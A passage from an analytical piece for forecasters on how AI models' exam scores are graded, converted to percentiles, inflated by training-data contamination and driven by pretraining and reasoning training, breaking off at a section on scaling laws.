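The written half is the least certain part of GPT-4's total score, and Martínez criticised how the researchers graded it. Official graders follow detailed guidance for each question, train beforehand and practise on 30 sample essays until their marks are consistent. The two graders in the GPT-4 study reported no such training or guidance. The human answers used for comparison came from Maryland, which hasn't said what marks they received. The graders also knew they were marking a model's answers, although the samples they showed to colleagues were unlabelled.

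Because scores are so bunched, small grading errors could change the rank a lot. Martínez calculated that a written score nine points lower would drop GPT-4 from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time takers. Nine points out of 200 is just over a quarter of a mark on the six-mark scale, and two careful graders could easily differ by that much.

The conversion from marks to points is another source of error, and it may have lowered GPT-4's score. As Reshetar explains, graders give a 6 to the best essays in the pile, whether or not they are perfect. NCBE then scales the marks so that their average and spread match the same candidates' multiple-choice scores. Katz and colleagues instead converted GPT-4's 4.2 marks out of 6 directly into 70% of the available points, or 140. Suppose, using invented figures, that human candidates averaged 3.5 marks with a standard deviation of 0.7, and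 140 on the multiple-choice half with a standard deviation of 18. GPT-4's 4.2 would then be one standard deviation above average and would scale to 158. The real figures could raise or lower GPT-4's score. A reliable rank would require the same graders to mark a large set of human essays alongside GPT-4's.

Katz and colleagues accept that they could not reproduce the official grading process, and they invite readers to judge the answers. They and Martínez agree that only very large grading errors could overturn the finding that GPT-4 passed, but much smaller errors would change its percentile.

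### AMC scores and the blank paper

GPT-4 scored 30 points on the AMC 10 by answering five of the 25 questions correctly, which is the average result for random guessing. A student who left every question blank would score 25 × 1.5 = 37.5 points, more than both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (36 points).

OpenAI estimated that a score of 30 ranked between the 6th and 12th percentiles, and a score of 38 between the 14th and 21st. A blank paper earns 37.5, so a rank between the 6th and 12th percentiles is not evidence that the test-taker could solve a few of the problems.

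GPT-4's 60 on the AMC 12 came from ten correct answers. Guessing produces ten or more less than 2% of the time, so the score is evidence of some mathematical ability. Its percentile also depends on whether the test-taker guesses or leaves questions blank. A model that can solve six problems and guesses the other 19 will average about 59 points, while a student who solves the same six and leaves the rest blank gets 64.5.

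The score distributions for the 2022 AMC contests had not come out when OpenAI wrote its report, so it used the distributions from the two November 2021 editions. It looked up GPT-4's score in both and reported the lowest and highest percentiles, which were the 45th and 66th for the AMC 12. This range reflects the difference between the two 2021 papers, but the 2022 paper may have been harder or easier than both.

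Human scores on the AMC 12 are bunched together too, so a small difference in score can change the percentile a lot. The version of GPT-4 that could not see images scored 48, which is two correct answers out of 25 below the version that could. It ranked between the 19th and 40th percentiles, a range that does not overlap with the other version's.

Percentile ranges on AP exams are wide because there are only five grades, and everyone with the same grade gets the same range. GPT-4's 2 in English Language and Composition spans the 14th to the 44th percentile. GPT-3.5 also got a 2, so we can't tell from the percentiles whether the newer model had improved. OpenAI's chart uses the bottom of each range, which is why GPT-4's top grade in biology appears as the 85th percentile. In microeconomics, GPT-4 got a 5 with images, where the range starts at the 82nd percentile, and a 4 without them, where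 it starts at the 60th. A single question could have made that difference if the score was close to the boundary between grades.

### What forecasters should record

Forecasters who want to compare models over several years should start with the raw score. They can convert the number of correct answers into a scaled score or a percentile later, but often can't work backwards from a percentile. They also need to know the edition of the exam, because conversion tables and difficulty vary. For any percentile, they should note who was in the comparison group, when those people sat the exam and whether the group included repeaters. They should also note how many attempts the model made and whether the published score is the first, the average or the best.

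A useful record of GPT-4's AMC 12 result would show that the model got ten of 25 questions right on a 2022 paper, in a single scored run after OpenAI fixed a software fault, and that the percentile came from the November 2021 contests. A forecaster who also had the 2022 distribution could then replace OpenAI's estimated range with an actual rank. A question about whether a model will reach the "top 10% on the bar exam" needs the same details before anyone bets on it, because the answer could depend on whether the model is compared with the February or July test takers.

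## Whether the model has seen the questions before

A percentile compares a model with people who saw the questions for the first time. The model may have had the exam in its training data, because developers train on large parts of the web, where old exams circulate with their answers. AI researchers call this contamination. It can raise a score without improving the ability the exam is supposed to measure.

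A test is contaminated when one of its questions, or a close copy, was in the model's training data. Training on other problems of the same kind is practice, much as students prepare for the AMC by solving old AMC problems. OpenAI, for example, deliberately added some of the contest problems in the MATH benchmark's training set to GPT-4's data. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer contamination from the model's answers.

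### Searching the training data

A developer can check whether a model has seen an exam by searching the training data for its questions. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed everything except letters and digits from the exam questions and the training data. It then drew three random strings of 50 characters from each question and flagged the question as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training data. OpenAI scored the model on the full exam and on only the unflagged questions, and published the lower score.

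The share of flagged questions varied enormously. OpenAI flagged nothing on the bar exam, 7% of SAT Math, one question in 25 on each AMC paper, 39% of the LSAT and 73% of AP US History. The LSAT result is the most puzzling:

| LSAT questions | Number | GPT-4 correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 39 | 25 | 64.1% |
| Not flagged | 61 | 51 | 83.6% |
| All | 100 | 76 | 76.0% |

GPT-4 did much worse on the LSAT questions flagged as possibly in its training data than on the others, whereas memorisation should have made it do better. Extrapolating from the unflagged questions raised its score from 163 to 169, so OpenAI published the lower score.

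Chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than one time in twenty, but OpenAI made the same comparison for more than 30 exams and parts of exams, so one such result is not surprising. LSAT questions also come in groups that share a reading passage or, on the version GPT-4 took, a logic game, and a match in the shared text could flag the whole group. The 39 flagged questions may therefore come from only a few passages and games. If those were hard, GPT-4 would score lower on the flagged questions whether or not it had seen them.

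Some matches may also be false. A reading passage adapted from a magazine article could match the article even if the LSAT questions about it never appeared online. OpenAI searched for the question and its accompanying text but not the answer, and sometimes left out the answer choices. It acknowledged that this could produce extra false matches.

The Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* points out that the removed questions may have been the hardest, and that no one has taken an LSAT with 39% of its questions removed. The score of 169 is therefore not a better estimate of GPT-4's ability than the 163. Human success rates on each question could have shown whether the removed questions were harder, but OpenAI did not report them.

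The AMC 12 figures look even more dramatic because OpenAI flagged only one of the 25 questions. GPT-4 got that question wrong, so it scored 0% on flagged questions, where a right answer would have given it 100%. It got ten of the 24 unflagged questions right, or 41.67%.

That single flag is also odd because the paper dates from November 2022, and most of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021. The match could be a coincidence of standard wording, or the question could resemble an older one. It could also come from the small amount of newer data that was used in training, according to a footnote in OpenAI's report.

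OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect overall, since GPT-4 did worse on flagged questions about as often as it did better. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, for example, it got 76% of the flagged questions right and 60% of the rest. OpenAI's reasoning works only if flagged and unflagged questions are equally hard. One column of its detailed table also makes the gaps look smaller than they are. The caption defines the column as the unflagged percentage minus the flagged one. For the LSAT that difference is 19.5 points, but the table lists 10.01%, which is the relative increase from 76.0% to 83.6%.

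The search always catches an exact copy of a whole question, because any three strings drawn from the question will match. It is much worse at catching partial copies. The Kaitchup estimates that a long bar exam question contains about 1,500 different 50-character strings. If a study guide quotes 200 characters of that question, 151 of the strings, or about 10%, lie entirely inside the quotation. The chance that all three draws miss the quotation is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. The search would miss a copy of half the question about one time in seven.

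A check for matching runs of 50 characters misses almost all paraphrases. If a website's version of a problem changes a name or number every few words, it shares no such run with the original, although a model trained on its solution has learned the method. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the check superficial for this reason in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They suggested comparing meaning instead, by converting each text to a list of numbers called an embedding and calculating the distance between the lists. They admit that there is no objective way to decide how similar is too similar.

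OpenAI searched the data for the main stage of training but not the data for the later stage, in which human feedback shapes the model's answers, because the later set is far smaller and unlikely to contain any particular question.

### Comparing old problems with new ones

Outsiders who cannot search the training data can test a model on problems published before and after its knowledge cutoff. A sharp fall in accuracy at the cutoff suggests that the model had memorised the older problems.

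The clearest example comes from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. The programmer Horace He found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. If the two sets had been equally hard for GPT-4, the chance of all ten successes falling in the older set would have been about 1 in 185,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor then found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy Codeforces problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. The problems are unlikely to have become much harder in one week, so memorisation is by far the best explanation. When they gave GPT-4 only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest in which the problem had appeared, without internet access. Memorisation did not inflate OpenAI's published Codeforces rating for GPT-4, which came from recent contests and was below the 5th percentile.

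AI Snake Oil could not repeat the test on the bar exam or the LSAT, because its authors knew of no clean way to sort the questions by date. The AIME suits the test better because it has 30 new problems every February. But those problems come out yearly rather than weekly, and one year's papers may be harder than another's.

*Token Budget Saturation* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) tested a small reasoning model whose training data ends in July 2024. The model correctly answered 58.5% of 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, but only 36.7% of the 30 problems from 2025. The paper attributes the drop mainly to unfinished reasoning, though contamination could also produce this pattern. Within a limit of 10,000 tokens, the model finished reasoning on 62% of the older problems and 36.7% of the new ones. When it finished, it was right on 90% of the older problems and all of the new ones.

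This pattern is consistent with the 2025 problems being harder, as Oladri and colleagues suggest, but it does not rule out memorisation. A model that has seen a solution may finish its reasoning sooner, so memorisation could have raised the completion rate on the older problems. The model also correctly answered about five older problems, but no new ones, without finishing its reasoning, which the researchers think is probably due to partial memorisation. With 30 new problems, the 36.7% has a margin of error of about 17 points.

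Human scores can be used to adjust for differences in difficulty between exams. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck et al., 2025) compares models' results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME with those of human contestants. If the top tenth of students scored at least 9 on one year's paper and at least 8 on the next, a model that scored 8 on the second paper should have scored about 9 on the first. Many models scored higher on the 2024 AIME than this method predicts, often by 10% to 20%, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview did so by about 40%.

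The same comparison for HMMT, a tournament that Harvard and MIT students run, showed a much smaller discrepancy. HMMT is less well known, so training data probably contains fewer copies of its problems. The adjustment assumes that a change in difficulty affects people and models equally. That may not be true of a given exam paper, but it is hard to see why an error there would inflate AIME scores so much more than HMMT scores.

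### Giving the model part of a question

Another test checks whether a model can reproduce the exam's text. The researcher gives the model the first part of a problem and has it continue. A model that was not trained on the problem will usually produce a different ending.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with 83 AMC problems and with both AIME papers from 2024 and 2025. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model that specialises in mathematics, with Meta's Llama3.1-8B, which is about the same size. The table gives the share of problems for which each model reproduced the missing text exactly:

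| Contest | Model | 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.4% | 42.2% | 36.1% |
| AMC | Llama3.1-8B | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Llama3.1-8B | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | Llama3.1-8B | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

Given the first 60% of each AMC problem, Qwen reproduced the remaining text of 35 problems and Llama of none. Neither model could do this for any problem on the 2025 AIME, which took place after Qwen's release. Qwen's greater skill at mathematics can't explain its AMC result, because the missing wording of a question can't be worked out mathematically.

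The results with 80% of each problem shown are less reliable. Both models completed a few 2025 problems that they could not have seen, probably because AIME problems often end with a stock phrase asking for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. A fair test has to cut the problem early enough to remove more than the stock ending.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer. One MATH problem is to find how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model in the same family, was given only the opening words, which do not include 2²⁴. It wrote out the rest of the question and correctly answered 7. Llama made up a question about divisors and answered that instead. When given the first 60% of each of 500 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of them and Llama to 2.4%.

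Failing to recite a problem is weaker evidence about whether a model has seen it than succeeding, because the model may have learned the answer, or the trick that solves it, without being able to reproduce the wording. A model that can recite a problem might also have been able to solve it without having seen it. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen was also better than Llama at mathematics it could not have memorised.

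Researchers can test whether a model has seen a multiple-choice question by hiding one of the wrong answers and asking the model to supply it. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tried this on 513 MMLU questions in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, and GPT-4o reproduced the hidden choice word for word 15.6% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4o had seen some of the questions, though some choices are easy to guess from the others, such as the missing number in a regular series.

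Their headline figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, is much less convincing because it also counts questions in which the model correctly filled in a single missing word. Language models learn to predict words from context, so they can often do this on text they have never seen.

### Rewording the questions

If a model relies on familiar wording, changing the words should lower its score even when the right answer stays the same. Reddy M and Karmakar tested six models on 100 MMLU questions from six subjects. GPT-4o wrote two versions of each question, a paraphrase and a version that described the key people or things indirectly instead of naming them.

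The models averaged 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Professional law scores fell from 63.5% on the original questions to 43.7% on the indirect versions, a drop matched only by ethics. History scores fell by two points. A 20-point drop in law would be a serious warning for anyone who uses bar exam scores to forecast legal ability.

The study is too weak to support that conclusion. It used only about 17 questions per subject, so the drop in law amounts to three or four questions per model. Legal questions can also depend on exact wording, and an indirect description may leave out a fact that decides the case. Unless lawyers answer both versions, nobody can tell whether GPT-4o's paraphrases removed a memorised cue or changed the question. GPT-4o's own score rose nine points on the paraphrases it had written, which may be luck or may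 mean that it does better on its own wording.

Other results in the study give reason to doubt its scoring. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, got only 29.2% of the original questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A technical fault, such as answers cut off before the final letter, seems a more likely cause than ignorance. The study also gives the average for the original questions as 61.5% in one table and 66.0% in another, so the average drop on the indirect versions is either 7 or 11.5 points.

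Reddy M and Karmakar's method would be more useful with a control group of new questions reworded in the same way. If rewording lowered scores on the new questions as much as on the old ones, it would be making the questions harder. If it lowered them less, the extra drop on the old questions would be a reasonable estimate of how much the models had relied on familiar text.

### Using exams newer than the model

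Researchers can avoid much of this checking by using an exam written after the model was trained, as Ku did with the LSAT. The economist Bryan Caplan used a new exam of his own.

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, routinely tests models on new mathematics contests within hours or days. Its researchers run each model four times on every problem and mark any model released after the contest. The results show that contamination explains only part of the high scores. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, six days before the first of the year's two AIME papers. With its reasoning effort set to high, the model scored 86.7% across the two papers, slightly above the 84.4% that marks the top 1% of human participants.

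The older o1 scored 81.7% on the same papers, while OpenAI had reported 74% for an earlier version of o1 on the 2024 AIME. GPT-4o scored 11.7%, about as badly as it had on the 2024 problems. GPT-4o therefore still scored far below the reasoning models on problems that none of them could have seen.

MathArena has since extended the approach to written proofs. For the December 2025 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it sent the official graders solutions from models available at the time. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the project's later paper, reports that a DeepSeek model with added proof-checking software scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

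Choosing problems written after a model's stated training cutoff gives less protection than choosing problems written after its release, because later stages of training may use newer material, as the footnote about GPT-4 shows. A model cannot have trained on problems written after its release, unless the developer updates it without changing its name. *USA* (2026), a study of training methods that uses the 2025 AIME, notes that the contest reduces the risk of earlier exposure only for models whose training data ends before February 2025.

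Many well-known scores fail the stricter test. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, six months after the 2025 AIME, on which OpenAI reported a score of 94.6%. *EEFSUVA* (2025) raises the same concern about GPT-5's results on HMMT and the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and responds by introducing a set of problems from lesser-known olympiads. Such problems probably have fewer copies online, though older ones have had more time to get into the training data.

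An exam can also influence a model that was not trained on its questions. If developers build several versions and release the one with the best AIME score, that score will be partly luck, for the same reason that taking the best of many prompts overstates GPT-3.5's bar exam result. A model with web search can also look up published answers during the test. MathArena does not allow search on its research questions, which come from public papers.

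A newly written problem may closely resemble one already on the web. Balunovic and colleagues used an AI research tool to search the web and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. The first AIME problem requires finding the number bases b for which b + 7 divides 9b + 7, and someone had already asked this on Quora. The solution takes one step. Because 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. A model that had learned this from the web would have needed little further reasoning to solve the AIME problem.

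The researchers judged that the eight problems did not affect the overall results. Most were among the easier ones, which strong models would probably have solved anyway. But a few familiar problems could make up much of the score of a weak model that solves only a quarter of the exam.

New contests also become too easy for the best models. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) reports that, in MathArena's September 2026 results, both GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 100% on the 2026 AIME. A new AIME still shows whether a small or cheap model can do contest mathematics, but it can no longer be used to rank the best models.

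### How contamination distorts a trend

Forecasters care less about one inflated score than about the direction of a series of scores, and contamination can make progress look faster or slower than it is. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of an exam's questions and always gets those right, and that it solves a share p of the questions it has not seen. Its score will be m + (1 − m) × p. Here are three successive models on the same old exam, with invented figures:

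| Model | Memorised (m) | Solves when new (p) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 40% | 30% | 58% |
| C | 40% | 60% | 76% |

The exam came out after model A was trained but before model B was. From A to B, the score rises by 38 points, but real ability rises by only 10. From B to C, the score rises by 18 points, but ability rises by 30. Progress tripled, but a forecaster who saw only the scores would conclude that it had slowed by about half.

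The inflation equals m × (1 − p), so it is larger for weaker models and shrinks towards zero as a model becomes able to solve every question unaided. In this example it adds 28 points to B's score and 16 to C's, which makes the two models look closer in ability than they are.

Contamination can also mislead people about why a model's score improved. Earlier studies had found that Qwen models improved on the MATH benchmark even when their training rewarded answers at random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this, then repeated the training on arithmetic problems that a program had just generated. On these problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They concluded that the random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve answers it had already memorised. A forecaster who relied on the MATH gains alone might have expected random rewards to improve models on new problems too.

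Plotting each model's score on the first contest held after its release would give a cleaner trend line. The scores would need adjusting for difficulty because they would come from different contests, and a single year's AIME has only 30 problems, which leaves a wide margin of error. But these errors can raise or lower scores, whereas memorisation mostly raises them.

The same principle applies to the wording of forecasting questions. The threshold in "Will any model score 95% on the 2025 AIME by 2027?" becomes easier to reach every year, because each new model has had more chance to train on that exam. A question about the first AIME held after the model's release avoids this problem.

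## What makes scores rise from one model to the next

In March 2023 GPT-4 answered 76 of 100 LSAT questions correctly. By the end of 2025, several models were missing about one question in 77. Some causes of that rise can't continue, though a forecaster who extends the trend assumes they will. According to OpenAI, GPT-4's ability to see diagrams raised its score on the quantitative part of the GRE from 157 to 163 out of 170, but later models can't gain that ability again. LSAC also dropped the logic games after GPT-4's test, so the later models took a different version of the LSAT.

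### Pretraining and human feedback

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

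To find out which stage produced the exam scores, OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to GPT-4 both before and after the feedback training. The base model averaged 73.7% and the finished model 74.0%. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. Some individual exams moved a lot, though few questions lie behind the changes:

| Exam | Before feedback | After feedback | Change in correct answers |
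|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% | +5 of 100 |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% | −3 of 58 |
| AMC 10 | 28.0% | 24.0% | −1 of 25 |
| AMC 12 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +3 of 25 |
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 of 60 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% | −8 of 60 |

(The later scores match those of the version of GPT-4 that could not see images, which is why the AMC 12 figure is eight correct answers and not ten.)

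If two equally able models each took a 100-question LSAT and luck on each question were independent, their scores would differ by five or more answers about half the time. A single short exam can be especially misleading. The average over 28 exams suggests that almost none of the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 came from human feedback. The AMC 12 alone would suggest that all of it did, because GPT-4's base model got five answers right, the same as GPT-3.5.

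OpenAI compared the GPT-4 base model with the version further trained on human feedback and concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. That seems right for multiple-choice questions, but the comparison left out written answers, where a model that follows instructions well has an advantage. It covered 28 exams, which did not include the bar exam. The prompts also gave both versions solved examples with explanations, which helped the base model somewhat with a skill that feedback training normally teaches.

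Feedback training did change other results. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came after feedback training. On a sample of MMLU questions, the training also made GPT-4's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers were correct.

"Pretraining" covers several causes, including more computing power, better data and better model design. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and computing budget, so outsiders can't divide the rise from 149 to 163 on the LSAT among these causes. That makes it hard to extrapolate scores from computing power alone.

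### Training models to reason

LSAT scores then rose slowly, reaching about 80% correct in Meta's tests of July 2024. Two months later, OpenAI's o1 got almost all the questions right, according to the Center for AI Policy.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length. The model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first failed. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. But OpenAI's charts plot computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each similar gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power.

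The benefit depended heavily on the test. Compared with GPT-4o, o1 cut the error rate on MATH from 39.7% to 5.2%, but on MMLU only from 12.0% to 9.2%. Many MMLU questions require knowing a fact, and a model that never learned the fact can't always work it out by thinking longer. A forecast based only on the MATH results would have greatly overestimated the improvement on MMLU.

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, expresses the gain from reasoning as a multiple of pretraining compute. The researchers fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for a family of non-reasoning models. They used it to estimate how much pretraining compute such a model would need to match a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the compute used for the reasoning model's non-reasoning counterpart. For o1 and its counterpart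 GPT-4o, the multiple was about nine on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

Across three science and mathematics tests, the estimates centred on roughly ten. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its long thinking switched on and off, and attributed about half the gain to the training and half to the extra thinking. All these figures are rough, because Epoch AI had few models to fit the curve to and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. About a tenth of the tests it examined showed essentially no benefit from reasoning, including one in which models guess where a photograph was taken.

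### Ku's study of the LSAT

The most detailed evidence on reasoning and the LSAT comes from Ku, who tested six large reasoning models and two small ones. The small models have about 1% as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek trained them to imitate R1's written reasoning, a technique called distillation. All eight models answered the 77 questions on the April 2025 LSAT and 1,037 older questions. Ku submitted each question separately, so a model working on a reading passage never saw the other questions about it.

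For the main results, Ku used a short prompt that only asked for the answer. In a second prompt, Ku told the model it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and gave it a five-step method. A third prompt required a single-letter answer. Ku also shuffled the answer choices and, in a separate experiment, collected five responses to every question. The table shows how many of the 77 questions each model got right. The "repeat" column uses the first of the five responses to each question, and the last column gives accuracy on the older questions with the short prompt.

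| Model | Short prompt | Expert prompt | Letter only | Shuffled | Repeat | Older questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 75 | 75 | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76 | 74 | 74 | 76 | 72 | 97.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 74 | 76 | 75 | 75 | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 77 | 77 | 76 | 76 | 97.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 77 | 76 | 74 | 76 | 75 | 97.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 71 | 72 | 72 | 73 | 72 | 93.2% |
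| R1 Distill 7B | 43 | 39 | 39 | 38 | 40 | 56.7% |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 41 | 46 | 54 | 50 | 43 | 63.2% |

Kimi K2 Thinking's perfect score came from one of its five runs. DeepSeek-R1 had two perfect runs and the best average.

Changing the prompt no longer raises scores much, at least on this exam. On the older questions, it changed the score of each of the six large models by at most 0.8 percentage points, whereas in Martínez's tests it changed GPT-4's bar exam score by almost nine points. A likely reason is that a reasoning model generates reasoning before it answers, even when the prompt asks for only a letter.

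Taking the most common of five answers also added little, raising GPT-5 from 97.3% to 99.0% on the older questions. GPT-5's first answers were wrong on 28 of the 1,037 questions, and the vote corrected 18 of them, so most of its errors were occasional slips. The improvement looks small only because there were few errors to correct. These figures only partly support Ku's conclusion that the best models' errors are "deterministic", meaning that a model makes the same mistake every time.

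Writing out long reasoning is not enough to answer a question correctly, as the small models' results show. In one April 2025 question, a researcher argues that Massachusetts was not the first government outside China to issue paper currency, because New France had paid its soldiers in playing cards five years earlier. The argument works only if the cards were made of paper, and all six large models chose that answer. One small model chose an irrelevant statement about playing cards in Massachusetts, while the other switched between two wrong answers before choosing one.

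Ku then trained the smaller 7B model to grade its own reasoning, using official explanations for 209 other questions. When this grader picked the best of five attempts, the model got 49 of the 77 questions right, compared with 43 for a majority vote. It got nine questions right that the vote had missed and lost three that the vote had got right, a difference that could be due to luck.

Ku takes the similar scores on old and new questions as evidence against memorisation. This comparison is a weak test for the best models, because memorisation adds little to a score that is already near the maximum. It is a better test for the 7B model, because memorisation could have raised its score on the old questions much more, yet it scored almost the same on both sets.

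### Turning the thinking off

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 allow users to switch off the long reasoning, so Ku could measure its effect directly:

| Model and questions | Thinking on | Thinking off | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, April 2025 | 98.7% | 93.5% | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4, April 2025 | 98.7% | 90.9% | 7.8 |
| GPT-5, older questions | 98.8% | 95.5% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4, older questions | 97.9% | 95.4% | 2.5 |

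The largest loss, nearly eight points, is six questions. The older set gives a more reliable estimate, about three points. Most of the loss was in logical reasoning, where Opus 4 dropped 3.9 points on the older questions, compared with 0.2 in reading comprehension. Three points is still a large effect when scores are this high, because thinking removed nearly three-quarters of GPT-5's errors on the older questions and more than half of Opus 4's.

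Even so, with thinking off, both models got more than 95% of the older questions right, far above the 76% GPT-4 got on a different exam paper. Thinking during the test therefore seems to explain only a small part of the rise since 2023. The rest could come from better pretraining, or from reasoning training whose benefits remain when long thinking is off, as Epoch AI's estimate for Claude suggests. Ku's experiment can't separate these causes. The short prompt also let the models reason in their visible answers, so they may still have reasoned with thinking off. Combining the letter-only prompt with thinking off would have been a cleaner test.

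### How surprising the perfect score was

Kimi's perfect score does not necessarily show a new level of ability. Its 97.2% on the older questions was the lowest of the five leading models. If it has a 97.2% chance of answering each new question correctly, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all 77 right is 0.972⁷⁷, or about 11%.

Kimi was not the only model that could have made the headline, however. The same calculation gives GPT-5 a 39% chance, Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%, Claude Opus 4 20%, DeepSeek-R1 17% and QwQ-32B less than 1%. The chance that all six would miss at least one question is

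0.61 × 0.66 × 0.80 × 0.83 × 0.89 × 0.996 ≈ 0.24.

At least one of them would therefore get a perfect score about 76% of the time. This probably overstates the chance, because several models can miss the same badly worded or unusually hard question. If the models' failures overlapped completely, the chance would fall to GPT-5's 39%. Ku's repeated runs also suggest that errors are not fully independent. The six large models produced 30 papers in total, and three were perfect, compared with about six expected from the calculation.

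Even 39% is high enough that a perfect paper should not surprise anyone who knew the models' accuracy on older tests. The perfect paper also didn't raise the scaled score, because 76 correct answers convert to 180 on this edition as well. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 would all have received the same 180 as Kimi with the short prompt.

### Saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest the test allows in practice. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near that maximum, the paper calls it stagnation. The LSAT has gone through both. In mid-2024 the leading models scored around 80% with overlapping margins of error, and a forecaster might have taken that for a limit. Reasoning models then scored higher. The leading models' scores are now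 close together again, but this time almost no wrong answers remain to be corrected.

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index, e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance. The index approaches 1 as the models become harder to tell apart. In calculating the standard error, they replace the number of questions with its square root so that very large tests don't dominate the results. On this index, Ku's results with the short prompt score 0.70 for the April 2025 LSAT and 0.81 for the older questions, both in the band that Akhtar and colleagues label "high".

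If the formula used the full 1,037 questions instead of the square root of that number, GPT-5's 1.6-point lead over Kimi would be 2.6 standard errors, which would normally count as a real difference, and the index would fall almost to zero. Ku's repeat run suggests that the higher index is closer to the truth. In that run, the five leading models all scored between 97.1% and 97.6% on the older questions, and GPT-5 led Kimi by only 0.1 points.

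Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 tests they studied were saturated, and that older tests were more likely to be. Keeping the questions private did not seem to prevent saturation, although only four of the 60 were private. New editions of the LSAT won't prevent it either, because they differ only slightly in difficulty. A model that gets 98% on one will probably get about 98% on the next.

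Models can still improve a great deal after their exam scores approach the maximum. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. The original DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.7 on the index, Kimi K2 Thinking 146.1 and GPT-5 150.0. The gap between R1 and GPT-5 is about nine months of progress at that rate, yet each missed only one question on the April 2025 LSAT with the short prompt. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 12.5 points higher than GPT-5 on the index, at 162.5, but could beat it by at most one question on that LSAT.

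Some developers have stopped reporting scores on MMLU and MATH-500 (a selection of MATH problems), as happened earlier with the LSAT, so forecasters lack these scores for newer models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no scores for either test. It adds that a missing score doesn't prove saturation, because a developer may omit a test to save money or to make a model look better.

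Near the top of the scale, even a correct forecast of a model's ability predicts its exam result poorly. Suppose a new model will answer 99.5% of LSAT questions correctly, compared with 98.8% for GPT-5, and so makes fewer than half as many errors. If both take a new 77-question test and their errors are independent, the new model will get the higher raw score only about 48% of the time. It will tie with GPT-5 about 37% of the time and score lower the remaining 15%.

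## Predicting scores from smaller models and computing power

Training a large model is expensive, so developers try to estimate how good it will be before they finish it. They train much smaller models the same way, plot each one's results against the computing power used to train it, and extend the curve to the computing power planned for the large model. Researchers call this curve a scaling law. They usually measure computing power, or compute, as the number of arithmetic operations in training, which is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. A model with 12 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10²² operations.

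### GPT-4's two published predictions

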